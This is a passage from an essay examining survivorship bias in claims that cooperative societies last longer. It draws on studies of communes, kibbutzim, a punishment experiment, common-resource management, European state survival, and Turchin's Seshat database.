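The directory also began from communes that already existed. *Paradise Lost* (Kitts 2009) analysed American communes from 1609 to 1965 and found strong evidence that a commune's risk of folding falls as it matures and rises again when it is old. A list that starts with established communes therefore leaves out many early failures, and religion may have made the most difference at that stage. The directory also left out Hutterite colonies and traditional monasteries, which are religious and often very long-lived.

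Even the number of failures after 1995 is uncertain, because Bader and colleagues dropped the 96 communes they could not trace. If all 96 had folded, a third of the communes in the directory would have ended within five years, not a fifth.

### Which kibbutzim went on sharing

Sharing all income is about as cooperative as a community can get, but modern communes that required it survived at about the same rate as those that did not, 83 per cent against 84 per cent. The economist Ran Abramitzky found a likely reason in the kibbutzim, Israeli communities founded on equal incomes, where the most productive members were the most likely to leave (*The Limits of Equality*, 2008).

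A made-up kibbutz of three members shows how equal sharing can break up a community. The members could earn 6, 10 and 14 outside. Inside, they pool what they produce and get 10 each, so the third member does better by leaving. The other two then get 8 each, so the second leaves as well. Now suppose the kibbutz also owns houses and a factory that are worth 5 a year to each member and that members can't take with them. Each member then gets 15, so no one gains by leaving. If a crisis cuts that benefit to 1 each, the member who could earn 14 leaves. The other two each get 8 from pooled income plus half of the total benefit of 3, or 9.5, so the second member leaves too.

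Abramitzky called wealth a lock-in device for this reason. He tested the idea using a financial crisis in the late 1980s that hit some kibbutzim much harder than others. Wealthier kibbutzim lost fewer members and kept their incomes more equal. Strong ideology also helped preserve equality. Many of the others began to pay members according to their work.

The kibbutzim that still share equally are richer than the rest, and Abramitzky's evidence suggests that wealth allowed them to go on sharing. Someone who visited only these kibbutzim might instead infer that sharing makes a community prosper. The crisis was not a perfect experiment, because kibbutzim that had borrowed too much may have been worse run from the start. But it shows the danger in the third premise, that societies lasted because they cooperated. Bader and colleagues suspected something similar about land, which may have helped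 communes survive or may only have been a sign of sound finances.

A list of closed kibbutzim would not have shown any of this, because most kibbutzim that stopped cooperating through equal sharing still exist.

### Two groups in the laboratory

In communes and kibbutzim, the people, the rules and the wealth all vary together. Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach controlled the rules in a 2006 laboratory experiment, in which players repeatedly chose between a group that could punish and one that could not. The 84 participants played 30 rounds in seven sets of twelve. These details come from Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), who repeated the experiment with the original software and instructions in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*.

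At the start of each round, every player joined either the sanctioning group or the sanction-free group. Each then received 20 tokens and could put any number into a common fund, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and split evenly among the members of that group:

earnings from the fund stage = 20 − own contribution + 1.6 × average contribution in the group

Everyone then got 20 more tokens. Members of the sanctioning group saw what the others had contributed and could use each token to either raise another player's earnings by one or cut them by three.

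Each player ends the round with 52 tokens if all twelve contribute everything, and with 40 if nobody contributes. But a player who contributes nothing while the other eleven contribute everything ends with about 69, which is 17 more than by contributing everything. The others can cancel this gain by spending a total of six tokens.

| | Sanctioning group | Sanction-free group |
|---|---|---|
| Players choosing it, round 1 | 36.9% | 63.1% |
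| Average contribution, round 1 | 13.0 | 7.2 |
| Average earnings, round 1 | 39.2 | 44.3 |
| Average earnings before round 5 | 36.7 | 42.6 |
| Average earnings after round 5 | 47.1 | 41.4 |
| Players choosing it, round 30 | 92.9% | 7.1% |
| Average contribution, round 30 | 19.3 | 3.2 |
| Average earnings, round 30 | 51.4 | 41.9 |

Most players avoided the sanctioning group at first, and those who joined it earned less, because punishing costs the punisher as well as the target. After about five rounds, its members were earning more than the other group. Players could see both groups' average results before choosing, and they moved to the sanctioning group, which by the end was earning almost the maximum possible. In their abstract, which Giberson (2006) quoted in the blog post *Punish or Perish?*, the three experimenters described the other group as "fully depopulated", though six of the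 84 players still chose it in the last round.

An experiment like this avoids survivorship bias because the experimenters know the founding share and keep the losing side's records. The sanction-free group nearly emptied, but the data still include every choice made in it, even those of people who later left. A historian who arrived in round 30 would have seen a rich community that punished free riders and a handful of poor people outside it. The historian would have picked the right winner without knowing that most people had disliked its rules or that it had begun by making its members poorer.

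The replication shows how much else is missed by looking only at the last round. Lo Iacono and colleagues ran the experiment in seven European cities, with 144 people in each. The original result held up fully in five cities and was weaker, but in the same direction, in Oxford and Warsaw. The odds rule, which divides the final odds by the founding odds, measures how far each population moved.

| | Chose sanctions, round 1 | Chose sanctions, round 30 | Growth in odds |
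|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | 36.9% | 92.9% | 22-fold |
| Utrecht | 56.3% | 91.7% | 8.6-fold |
| Valencia | 68.8% | 91.7% | 5-fold |
| Oxford | 56.9% | 63.9% | 1.3-fold |

Utrecht and Valencia ended with about the same share of players in the sanctioning group, but far more people in Valencia had wanted sanctions from the start. Valencia was also much less cooperative. Its sanctioning group contributed only 10.7 tokens on average in the last round and did not earn more than the group without sanctions until after round 10. In Oxford, nearly two thirds of the players ended up in the sanctioning group, but most of them would have chosen it anyway.

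### Forests, fisheries and canals

Elinor Ostrom, the political scientist who described the fishermen of Alanya, drew up eight design principles in 1990 for communities that share a forest, a fishery or an irrigation system. She found them by looking for what the long-lasting systems had in common. As Geddes said of studying successes, this is a good way to find possible causes but not to test them, which also requires looking at the systems that failed.

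Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, collected 91 later studies, which described 77 cases in enough detail to code. For each case they recorded whether the community had managed its resource successfully over the long term or had clearly failed, and which of the principles it met. They split three of the principles in two, which made eleven. Some of the results, as percentages of the cases with enough information, are these:

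| Principle | Present in successes | Present in failures |
|---|---|---|
| Clear rules on who may use the resource | 94% (31 of 33) | 27% (8 of 30) |
| Benefits in proportion to work or money put in | 92% (11 of 12) | 10% (1 of 10) |
| Monitors who are users or answer to them | 93% (27 of 29) | 11% (1 of 9) |
| Government accepts the users' right to organise | 90% (28 of 31) | 65% (13 of 20) |
| Small bodies nested inside larger ones | 87% (27 of 31) | 65% (13 of 20) |
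| Users help to change the rules | 77% (20 of 26) | 30% (7 of 23) |
| Penalties that rise with the offence | 76% (13 of 17) | 37% (7 of 19) |

A study of the successful communities alone would have supported every principle but ranked them in the wrong order. Letting users change the rules distinguished successes from failures better than government acceptance did. More of the successful communities had government acceptance than let users change the rules. But two thirds of the failures also had government acceptance, while fewer than a third let users change the rules.

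Cox and colleagues describe two forests in Nepal, from a study by Gautam and Shivakoti, that show why accountable monitors might matter so much. In one, households paid two guards themselves and supervised their work. In the other, the local authorities paid the guards, the users had no say over them, and people were taking too much timber by the end of the study.

Cox and colleagues did not have a complete roster, and nobody knows what share of all shared forests and fisheries fail, but their comparison did not require knowing this. If the failures in the literature are fairly typical of failures in general, the right-hand column is correct however many failures there were. Researchers can therefore correct for survivorship bias with a fair sample of failures, which is much easier to get than a full list.

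The gaps in the table are probably still too wide. Cox and colleagues left out cases with mixed or unclear outcomes, leaving only clear successes and failures. They also relied on writers who already knew the outcomes, which leaves room for hindsight bias. Causation can also run in reverse. In a study of 95 community forests in India, Agrawal and Chhatre found guards more often where the forest was in poor condition, because villagers hired them to stop the damage.

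### How far the results carry

No list of communes is quite complete, and the shortest-lived groups are the easiest to miss. Suppose 100 religious and 100 secular communes began in the nineteenth century and survived ten years at the rates Stephan and Stephan found, 63 and 17 per cent. If historians lost track of every commune that folded in its first year, they would miss about 5 religious communes and 16 secular ones. They would then put ten-year survival at 66 and 20 per cent, and religion would look slightly less helpful than it was.

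The error could go the other way if small sects left fewer records than secular reformers, who liked to publish. But to bring religious survival down to 17 per cent, historians would have to have missed about 270 failed religious communes for every 100 religious ones they listed, and no failed secular ones. Missing failures are therefore very unlikely to explain the religious advantage in the nineteenth century, though differences in who joined may. People who choose a life of fasting and shared property are probably more devoted than most to begin with, and a commune full of them might last under almost any rules.

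Communities also choose their members. The Forward's *Why The Idea Of An Egalitarian Kibbutz Was Always A Myth*, a review of Abramitzky's later book on the kibbutz, notes that kibbutzim excluded unskilled workers and Jews who were not of Ashkenazi (central and eastern European) descent. A group that can turn away people it expects to be a burden can share equally more easily than a state, which has to deal with everyone born in it. In the experiment, such sorting can explain some of the early difference in contributions but hardly the results of the last round, when nearly everyone was in the same group. Moving was also free for the players, and they could compare both groups' earnings before every choice, which few real migrants can do. All the players in the replication were in European cities, and Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter found that people in some societies also punish the generous.

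The groups were also very small by historical standards. The modern communes averaged 18 members, and the experimental sets had 12. They lived under a state that enforced their contracts and would have arrested anyone who attacked them. When a commune failed, its members went home. The directory that Bader and colleagues used accepted only nonviolent groups that let their members leave, so it cannot show how voluntary cooperation fares against coercion.

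Above all, none of these groups faced conquest. The Separatists of Zoar, German pacifists who settled in Ohio in 1817, held their property in common until 1898. They could do so partly because no neighbouring commune was free to seize their farm. The Cathars had no such protection, and neither did most of the polities that Carneiro counted.

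## States that disappeared

The states of Europe, unlike the communes, had neighbours who were free to conquer them, and most of those states no longer exist. In *The Formation of National States in Western Europe* (1975), the American sociologist Charles Tilly wrote that Europe had some five hundred more or less independent political units in 1500 and about twenty-five in 1900. He thought war was the main cause of the decline, writing that "War made the state, and the state made war." Cannon, fortresses and standing armies made war increasingly expensive, and rulers who could not get enough men and money out of their subjects lost land to rulers who could.

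If war eliminated badly organised states, the survivors ought to be well organised, and perhaps cooperative too. This inference leads to the second premise of the argument from history, but Tilly himself was wary of reasoning from survivors. He noted that most attempts to build a state had failed and that only the successes had left good records.

### Births as well as deaths

Tilly's totals depend heavily on how small a lordship can be and still count as a state. *War Did Make States* (Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues, 2023) reports that his later estimate for 1500 was two hundred. *Millennium of European State Formation*, Stuurman's review of Tilly's 1990 book, gives more than 1,000 states around the year 900 or 1000 and about 30 in the twentieth century.

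A falling number of states also hides how many ended, because new ones kept forming. Abramson (2017), in *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State*, listed European states from 1100 to 1790 and used the county of Nassau, in western Germany, to explain his procedure. Nassau enters the list in 1160, after its counts had claimed the right to tax, collect tolls and hold courts. In 1255 two brothers divided it. After one died in 1303, his half split into three, which made four Nassaus. One of the four, Siegen, conquered Dillenburg in 1328 and Hadamar in 1394. Someone who compared only 1160 and 1394 would see one state become two and miss both conquests.

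On Abramson's list, the number of European states fell from 263 in 1490 to 215 in 1790, a small drop for three centuries of war. If about twenty-five remained in 1900, as Tilly estimated, most of the decline came after 1790, although Abramson and Tilly defined states differently. In 1803 and 1806, settlements made under pressure from Napoleon abolished most of the little principalities, church lands and free cities of the Holy Roman Empire, the loose union that covered much of central Europe. Well governed states disappeared along with badly governed ones, so these losses are closer to one event than to dozens of separate tests of organisation.

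### Leagues of towns

Hendrik Spruyt's *The Sovereign State and Its Competitors* (1994) covers the losers in more detail. He argues that medieval towns enriched by trade protected themselves in different ways. In France they allied with the king, and in Italy they became city-states that ruled the surrounding countryside. In Germany, where the emperor gave them little help, they formed leagues, the best known being the Hansa, an association of trading towns around the Baltic and the North Sea.

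The leagues were the closest medieval Europe came to large-scale cooperation without a ruler, and they had a correspondingly large free-rider problem. The Hansa relied on its towns to pay voluntarily, and its only punishment for a town that refused was expulsion. Abramson writes that it could not make all its members fight when it went to war with Denmark in 1360. The Swabian League, an alliance of south German towns, raised more than 12,000 infantry and 1,200 cavalry in 1385, a force comparable to those of the major powers. But its army could not manoeuvre without the consent of some forty commissioners, each representing a town, and partly for that reason it lost to a smaller force of lords at Döffingen in 1388.

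In Spruyt's account, kings won more through how they governed than through conquest. They could impose a single coinage, standard weights and one system of courts, and they could make their subjects keep the treaties they signed. The Hansa, by contrast, would not give the English a full list of its members. Rulers elsewhere copied the royal arrangements, and kings preferred to deal with governments like their own. City-states held out longer than leagues because each had one government for a definite territory. Venice stayed independent until 1797.

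Spruyt also objected to what he called Tilly's "Darwinian" theorising, arguing that many states survived by finding allies and bargaining. His comparison rests mostly on one large example of each kind of organisation, so it is hard to separate the effects of organisation from those of wealth or location. The Hansa also did not fail quickly. It beat Denmark in a second war that ended in 1370, and its towns kept holding assemblies until 1669.

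Abramson's list of states omits the Hansa because he treats leagues as associations of states, much like international organisations today, and counts their member towns separately. Lübeck, the leading Hanseatic town, enters the list in 1226, when it gained the right to collect its own taxes, and it outlived the league. The list therefore does not count the end of the Hansa, Europe's best-known experiment in voluntary cooperation between towns, as the death of a state.

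### Small states that outlasted large ones

Abramson counts as a state any organisation with a clear preponderance of force over a fixed territory. It must be free of foreign military occupation and able to tax, and territories that share one ruler count as a single state. He took most borders from two digital atlases, then added principalities, church lands and city-states that they had missed from older maps. Nearly all of these were small, so leaving them out would have biased any comparison of large and small states. He starts in 1100 because earlier records are too thin to show which small states existed.

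The average state grew from about 33,000 square kilometres in 1400 to 71,000 in 1790, as Tilly's theory would suggest, but a few very large states account for that growth. The median state shrank from about 15,100 square kilometres in 1100 to about 290 in 1790, slightly less than the area of Malta.

A shrinking median could simply reflect families like the Nassaus dividing their land, so Abramson also estimated how a state's size affected its hazard. In simplified form his model is

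hazard = (hazard of a typical state of that age) × size^δ

Abramson found that δ was positive, meaning that larger states were less likely to survive. A δ of zero would have meant that size made no difference, and a negative δ that large states were safer, as one would expect if war favoured them. Among states that had already lasted a century, one at the 75th percentile of size was about a third less likely to survive the next period than one at the 25th. The relation was much the same before, during and after the military changes that should have eliminated small states.

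His explanation is that before the French Revolution governments could hire their soldiers, and trading towns had the money to do so. Genoa raised 40,000 men in 1295, whereas the French army at the end of the Hundred Years War had perhaps 14,000. In the fifteenth century Venice took in 60 per cent more revenue than France. Small states multiplied in the belt of towns from the Low Countries through the Rhineland to northern Italy, and large ones formed around its edges, where towns were fewer and weaker.

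Small states may also have been good for towns, so Abramson needed something that changed the size of towns without directly changing borders. He divided Europe into squares of 10,000 square kilometres and used slow shifts in temperature, which changed how well the land suited wheat and so how many townspeople it could feed. Doubling a square's urban population added between about 0.4 and 0.9 of a state to it. The method fails if the climate also affected states in another way, for instance if poor harvests left a ruler unable to feed an army. Abramson calculates that his result would hold if this direct effect were up to about a third as large as the effect of towns.

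His work is evidence against treating a state's size as a sign that it was built to last. It offers only weak support for the idea that cooperation helped states survive. Some of the small states were towns whose citizens governed themselves, but others belonged to counts and bishops, and he attributes their survival to wealth.

### Cederman's defence of the war thesis

Abramson's critics could answer that he had tested a theory about war without data on wars. Cederman and colleagues took his borders for every fifth year from 1490 to 1790 and matched them with 346 wars between states. They counted a gain of land as war-related if one state took it from another during or just after a war in which the two were on opposite sides. This measure is cautious, because a province that a weak ruler gave up under threat would count as a peaceful loss.

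They also measured the size of states by the chance that two places picked at random belong to the same state, which rose from 0.09 in 1490 to 0.23 in 1790. One divided by this figure is the effective number of states, which fell from about eleven to about four, while the plain count fell by less than a fifth. Most states were still tiny in 1790, but a few great powers held far more of the map.

War explains much of their growth, but more for some states than for others. Prussia and Russia expanded mainly by fighting, while France gained somewhat more land in peace than in war. The Habsburgs of Austria acquired Bohemia and Hungary mostly by bargaining and inheritance, then took a great deal of land from the Ottoman Empire by force. Cederman and colleagues compared every pair of states in every five-year period, more than three million cases. They found that the larger of two states at war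 tended to gain at the expense of the smaller, and that states that had won land in earlier wars tended to win more.

In their analysis of state deaths, war by itself was only weakly linked to a state's end, and larger states were more likely to end, as Abramson had found. But this overall result combined two opposite patterns, with small states dying far more often than large ones in wartime and large states dying more often in peacetime. States commonly ended in peacetime through dynastic union, when one ruler inherited or married into another's lands. Philip Gorski and Vivek Sharma argue that such unions, helped by the practice of leaving everything to the eldest son, did more than war to reduce the number of states. They count twelve dynasties in 1300 and five in 1610.

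Abramson disagrees with Cederman and colleagues less than their titles suggest. Abramson studies which kind of state lasted and gives Nassau-Hadamar the same weight as Russia, while Cederman and colleagues study which kind expanded and give Russia many thousand times the weight. They accept that war and growth fed each other and that their regressions cannot fully separate cause from effect. When they compared each state only with itself at other times, the link between past conquests and new ones became too weak to distinguish from zero. The link held up when they compared each pair of states with itself at other times, which is the better test because a state may be fighting several neighbours at once and gaining from only one.

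Europe's consolidation reversed after the First World War. The chance that two random places in Europe shared a state stayed above 0.3 throughout the nineteenth century and reached 0.37 during the Second World War, but fell to 0.17 after the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke up. Europe had not been so divided since the early seventeenth century. Tilly's comparison stops in 1900, when the Habsburg, Ottoman and Russian empires still looked like survivors.

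### Which states count, and when they die

Whether a state's disappearance is counted can depend on which list of states is used, because a list can record the disappearance only of states it includes. The Correlates of War project, a database widely used by political scientists, lists the members of the international system from 1816. To be included before 1920, a state needed at least 500,000 people and resident diplomats from both Britain and France. Ryan Griffiths and Charles Butcher made a wider list for the same period, which requires only 10,000 people, control over a territory, and an independence that outsiders either accept or do not dispute. Their list includes many African and Asian states that European empires conquered, such as Asante, in what is now Ghana.

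Counting only states that had European embassies can greatly understate how many states disappeared. Suppose that 40 states have embassies, of which 10 disappear within a century, and that 100 have none, of which 90 disappear. The death rate is 25 per cent among states with embassies and 71 per cent among all 140. The omissions are also not random, because European governments seldom sent ambassadors to kingdoms they thought they could annex. A study that used only states with embassies to test whether cooperative states survived would therefore leave out most of the states that colonial armies destroyed, regardless of how well their people had cooperated.

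Deciding when a listed state has ended is no easier. Abramson borrows a rule from the Correlates of War that a state dies when a foreign army occupies it, so the Netherlands would have died in 1940 and come back in 1945. Tanisha Fazal, in her book *State Death*, counts a state as dead when it formally hands control of its foreign policy to another. By that test Bavaria died when it joined the German Empire in 1871, although it kept its king and parliament. Abramson also had to judge whether a merger had created a new state or ended one of the partners. Where the answer was unclear, he ran the analysis both ways, and the results were much the same.

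Fazal found that buffer states, which lie between two rival powers, were especially likely to die, because each rival feared that the other would seize them first. She also found that violent state death became rare after 1945, which she attributes to a norm against conquest. Both findings weaken the idea that states survive because they are well organised. However well a people organised themselves, they could still be in danger because they lived between two rivals, as the Poles did between Russia and Prussia. And since 1945 badly run states have had a much better chance of lasting, so a state's existence today is weak evidence that it is well organised.

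### Luck, merit and decay

Dates alone allow another kind of test. Samuel Arbesman studied the lifespans of about forty ancient empires in 2011 and found that they followed an exponential distribution, with an average of about 220 years. This is the pattern that a constant hazard produces. An empire's chance of ending next year is then the same whether it is ten years old or five hundred, and the share still standing after t years is

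share surviving = e^(−t / 220)

Of 1,000 such empires, about 103 would last five hundred years and about 11 would last a thousand. Like the winner of the coin-flip wars, those 11 need not have been any better than the rest, but historians would still write many books about their constitutions to explain why they lasted.

Other patterns of hazard would suggest other explanations. In the invented figures below, "luck" means that every state has a 0.4 per cent risk of ending each year, whatever its age. "Merit" means that half the states are strong, with an annual risk of 0.2 per cent, and half are weak, with an annual risk of 1 per cent. "Decay" means that every state becomes frailer with age, so that its annual risk rises from 0.1 per cent at its founding to 0.7 per cent at two hundred years and then stays there.

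| Chance of lasting another century | When founded | At 200 years old | At 400 years old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Merit | 59% | 74% | 80% |
| Decay | 78% | 50% | 50% |

If merit determines survival, weak states die early, and a state that has lasted four centuries is probably one of the strong ones. If states decay, an old state is more fragile than it was when young, and imitating its present institutions would be a mistake. If only luck matters, a state's age is no guide to its strength. Arbesman's result looks like what luck would produce, but merit and decay could also offset each other and keep the overall risk of collapse roughly constant as states age, and forty empires are too few to rule this out.

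In 2023, Marten Scheffer and colleagues published a survival analysis with many more cases. According to Washington State University, they compared the lifespans of 324 premodern states across five millennia and found that the risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off. In people, by contrast, the risk of dying keeps doubling every six or seven years. Scheffer said that "nobody had the idea to look at societies this way", although Arbesman and Abramson had done similar work earlier. He and his colleagues suggest several possible causes, including environmental damage, growing complexity, rising inequality and institutions that extract wealth from most people for the benefit of a few.

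Decaying cooperation would also fit the curve. A state whose founders trusted one another might lose that advantage over eight or ten generations as free riders became more common, as they did in both imaginary villages. But soil exhaustion would produce the same curve, so dates of founding and collapse are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

The rise in risk could also come partly from missing states. Suppose that the true risk is constant, so that 33 per cent of states end in every century. Of 1,000 states, 330 end in their first hundred years. If half of these left too little trace for anyone to list them, historians will know of 835 states, of which 165 ended in the first century, and will put the risk for that century at 20 per cent. If all the states that ended later are on record, the estimate for each later century will be the correct 33 per cent. The risk will then seem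 to rise and level off, although it never changed. Scheffer and colleagues found a similar pattern in many parts of the world, including Europe, where records are comparatively good, so missing states are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Checking the early years against the best-documented regions would show how much of the rise is real.

### Survivors that ruled by consent and by force

None of these lists records cooperation. Abramson recorded land and towns, Cederman and colleagues added wars and terrain, and Scheffer's team needed only dates. Tilly's 1975 list of six things that helped a state survive doesn't directly include cooperation either. The six are resources to tax, a sheltered position, a steady supply of capable leaders, success in war, a fairly uniform population, and an alliance between the ruler and powerful landowners.

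Bakka (1996), in *Elements in a Theory of State-Building*, tested Tilly's six factors by examining two states that kept their independence, the Netherlands and Prussia, and two that lost it, Bavaria and Württemberg. The Netherlands and Prussia had opposite forms of government. In the Netherlands, an assembly of provincial delegates threw off its prince and ruled for two centuries. In Brandenburg, the core of Prussia, the assembly voted its ruler money in 1653, which he used to raise an army. When the grant ran out, he used the army to keep collecting the tax, and then to force the assemblies of his other territories into submission. Yet around 1740 the two states had armies of the same size relative to their populations.

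Bavaria was an absolute monarchy on paper, but a committee of its old assembly still levied the taxes and paid them out. The prince never made unusual demands of his subjects, who paid far less than the Prussians did. The Bavarian army never exceeded 20,000 men and depended on French subsidies. Only 15 per cent of its officers were Bavarian, while up to 90 per cent of Prussia's officers were natives. Bakka concludes that institutions for turning wealth into soldiers were what saved states, whether or not taxpayers had consented.

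Four cases chosen by their outcome cannot establish that, and which states count as survivors depends on the date. The Allies abolished Prussia in 1947, while Bavaria still has its own parliament as a state within Germany. But Bakka's comparison does give a real example of tax rolls and regiments that look much the same with or without consent, since only one of the two surviving states had sent soldiers to collect taxes.

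Abramson's list could support a better test. It includes both free cities that taxed themselves and small counties and bishoprics in the same regions, under the same emperor and with many of the same enemies. If the free cities ended less often than neighbouring principalities of similar size and wealth, that would be some evidence that self-government helped a state last. This would be imperfect evidence about the effect of cooperation, because a few merchant families ran many of those cities and the poorer townspeople had little say in what they paid.

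## War and the growth of large states: the Seshat evidence

Abramson's list covers one region over seven centuries. Peter Turchin has tried to test the link between war and large states on every inhabited continent over ten thousand years. In *The Great Holocene Transformation* (2025), he uses data on about 800 societies to argue that competition between them, mostly through war, pushed them to grow and to develop institutions that let more and more people cooperate. He calls this theory cultural multilevel selection. In his account, the process produced oppression and inequality as well as institutions that improve people's welfare.

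This is the most serious current version of the claim that history rewards cooperative societies, because it has a mechanism, a database that includes fallen states, and a test against rival explanations.

### Provinces that leave and kingdoms that hold together

In *Multilevel Selection II*, Turchin describes a duke who dislikes taking orders from the king and would rather keep his province's taxes than share them with the capital. Suppose a kingdom has ten provinces, and each raises 10 in taxes and sends 4 to the king, who spends the 40 on an army. A duke who secedes keeps his 4, and the king's army shrinks only to 36, so the duke still has almost as much protection as before. Every duke can reason the same way. But if all ten secede, none can pay for an army worth more than 10, and a neighbouring kingdom that has stayed united can attack each in turn with an army worth 40.

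Within a kingdom, disloyal dukes do better than loyal ones, but kingdoms with loyal dukes do better than kingdoms without them. These two effects correspond to the opposing terms of the Price equation, applied to provinces instead of people. Turchin thinks the balance between them shifts, so that periods of unification alternate with periods of break-up. Larger polities tend to win wars, other things being equal, and he thinks this explains the trend towards larger polities over ten thousand years.

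His example is France. When Julius Caesar conquered Gaul, he found many tribes, most of them in larger confederations. The Romans turned the tribes' territories into about 300 districts and the confederations into about 60 larger units. Under the Carolingian kings the districts became counties. In the ninth century the Carolingian empire split into France, Germany and Lotharingia. France then broke up into duchies, the duchies into counties, and some counties into the lands around single castles. The Capetian kings reunited the country from the bottom up, starting around Paris and taking one castle at a time. On the eve of the Revolution France had 40 provinces, and a few, such as Auvergne, still bore the names of Gaulish confederations.

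The French example shows why large states have so many layers and that a defeated polity often survives as a province of the winner. But it follows a territory that became a great power. Lotharingia came out of the same division, and no dynasty ever reunited it. We therefore cannot infer from this example how often such attempts succeeded, or whether the Capetians won because their followers were unusually loyal.

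### How Seshat samples the past

Turchin and his colleagues launched Seshat, a global history database, in 2011. They sample places instead of states. They divided the world into ten regions and, within each, chose areas where complex societies had arisen early, late and in between, for a total of 35 areas. For each area, they record which polity held it at each century mark. UCLA Anderson Review's *Testing 17 Theories on the Development of Complex Civilizations* gives the example of the Konya Plain in modern Turkey, which belonged in turn to the Roman Empire, the Byzantine Empire, the Sultanate of Rum and the Ottoman Empire. The database includes all four of these fallen states, whereas a survey of existing states would include only Turkey.

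The main analysis so far is by Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*. It used more than 100 variables on 373 societies that existed between 9600 BC and AD 1900. The researchers gave each polity three scores for social complexity:

- **Scale** combines a polity's population, its territory and the population of its largest settlement. Because the researchers took logarithms, each extra point means a tenfold increase. A score of 3 corresponds to about 1,000 people and a score of 6 to a million.
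- **Hierarchy** is the average number of levels in the army, the administration and the pattern of settlements. A polity with five army ranks, four levels of officials and three sizes of settlement would score 4.
- **Government** is the share of eleven features that a polity had, including professional soldiers, full-time bureaucrats, examinations for officials, a legal code and courts.

Complex societies tend to have productive farms, good weapons and large public works all at once, so a simple correlation cannot show which came first. Turchin and colleagues therefore predicted an area's score in one century from its score a century earlier and the possible causes present at that earlier date. If an area had advanced weapons in 500 BC and a larger state by 400 BC, the later growth cannot have caused the earlier weapons.

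They tested 17 possible causes in more than 100,000 combinations and preferred the combination that fitted best after a penalty for each cause it included. The causes came from theories about farming, public works and trade, size, class conflict, religion and war. Two of them represented war. One was a score for military technology, built from 46 yes-or-no items on weapons, armour, fortifications and transport animals. The other was a score for whether iron and cavalry had reached the area, with 0 for neither, 1 for one and 2 for both.

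### Iron, cavalry and farming

Only the causes connected with war and farming had a consistent effect. The table gives the probability of seeing a link this strong by chance if no link existed.

| Possible cause | Scale | Hierarchy | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of iron and cavalry | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 |
| Military technology | above 0.05 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
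| Farm yields | below 0.05 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| Time since farming became common | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | above 0.05 |
| Public works, irrigation, markets, money | not in the best model | not in the best model | not in the best model |

The best-fitting equation for scale was

scale next century = −0.24 + 1.2 × scale − 0.04 × scale² + 0.10 × yield + 0.00002 × years of farming + 0.16 × iron and cavalry

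If an area produces one tonne per hectare and has farmed for 4,000 years without iron or cavalry, its scale settles at about 4.7, or a polity of some 50,000 people. If both iron and cavalry arrive and farming stays the same, scale reaches about 5.5 after three centuries, or 290,000 people, and eventually settles near 6.1, which is over a million. These populations are rough because Turchin and colleagues printed rounded coefficients, but the delay matches their observation that the first very large empires in each major part of Eurasia arose three or four centuries after cavalry.

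The equation accounts for about 90 per cent of the variation in scale, partly because most societies resemble what they were a century earlier. Without the terms for past scores, the models still account for between 58 and 71 per cent. The researchers also predicted each of the ten world regions from a model fitted to the other nine, and the predictions were almost as good.

Farming alone was not enough to produce a large state. Of 88 world regions where farming was common by 500 BC, 23 per cent had no state of 100,000 square kilometres or more before 1500.

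A 2013 simulation by Turchin, Thomas Currie, Edward Turner and Sergey Gavrilets supported the same conclusion. It divided a map of Africa and Eurasia into squares, whose polities fought one another. Military technology spread outwards from the steppe and made wars more destructive. Winners could impose on losers the burdensome institutions that hold large groups together, and polities that lacked such institutions tended to split. The model explained 65 per cent of the variation in where and when large states existed between 1500 BC and AD 1500. Without the spread of military technology, it explained only 16 per cent. The process Turchin describes could therefore have produced roughly the map that historians know, but another process might have done so too, for example if horses simply let rulers govern land further from their capitals.

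### Cooperation in the data

In a review symposium on the book, the economist Oded Galor called Turchin's theory rigorous and insightful but raised three objections to the evidence. The simplest is that Seshat has no direct measure of cooperation (Galor 2026, *Cultural Adaptation and the Uneven Emergence of Large-Scale Cooperation*).

A long chain of command or an examination for officials is evidence of coordination, but not necessarily of willing help. Turchin defines cooperation as people's capacity to coordinate towards collective goals when they could free-ride, and he thinks a polity's survival depends above all on cohesion among its elites. Galor likewise writes that war often rewarded cohesion within a ruling coalition rather than across the population. The theory could therefore be true of a few hundred nobles without being true of the peasants.

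Public works, such as roads, bridges, food stores and water supplies, are the closest measure in the data of what cooperation produces. In a model that also included war and farming, societies with more public works did not grow faster afterwards, though they should have if providing for the common good made societies grow. Public works are a poor measure of cooperation, since forced labour can build a road, but the result does not support the premise that societies spread because they cooperated.

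### Did war cause growth, or did cooperation cause both?

Galor also argues that well-coordinated societies were more likely to go to war because they could raise an army more cheaply. War and growth might then be correlated even if war did not cause growth. He adds that time lags do not solve the problem, because a society that cooperates well in one century usually does so in the next.

Suppose, for example, that half of all areas are cooperative and always have been. Their polities gain 0.2 points of scale a century and go to war in eight centuries out of ten. In the other areas, polities gain 0.05 points a century and go to war in two out of ten. War has no effect on growth in either group. But the average gain is 0.17 in the century after a war and 0.08 after a peaceful century, so war seems to roughly double growth.

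One remedy is to compare each area only with itself at other times. In the example, a cooperative area grows just as much after peace as after war, so the false effect disappears. Turchin and colleagues checked their models for lasting differences between areas in this way, and report that their main result held when they changed the specification. This method accounts for dispositions that never change, but not for ones that rise and fall over the centuries.

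The Seshat researchers also published a more specific answer four years before Galor's essay. Neither of their measures counts the wars that a polity chose to fight. Stateless people on the steppe north of the Black Sea and the Caspian were the first to fight on horseback, and the practice spread to the rest of Eurasia. *Rise of the war machines* (Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues, 2021), the earlier study on which this argument rests, found that a polity's size and form of government did not predict its later military technology. The предictors were major inventions such as riding and ironworking, the size of the world's population, and how close the polity lay to the main routes across Eurasia and Africa.

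Galor's claim that no outside shock can count as independent of a society's earlier cooperation seems too strong. Spaniards brought horses to the Americas in the sixteenth century, and by the eighteenth the Comanche dominated the southern Great Plains. Hawaii had at least four chiefdoms when Captain Cook arrived in 1778. Soon afterwards one chief, Kamehameha, got hold of Western weapons and united the islands. The earlier habits of the Comanche and the Hawaiians can't explain when the horses or guns arrived. But we don't know whether Kamehameha's followers cooperated better than his rivals' did.

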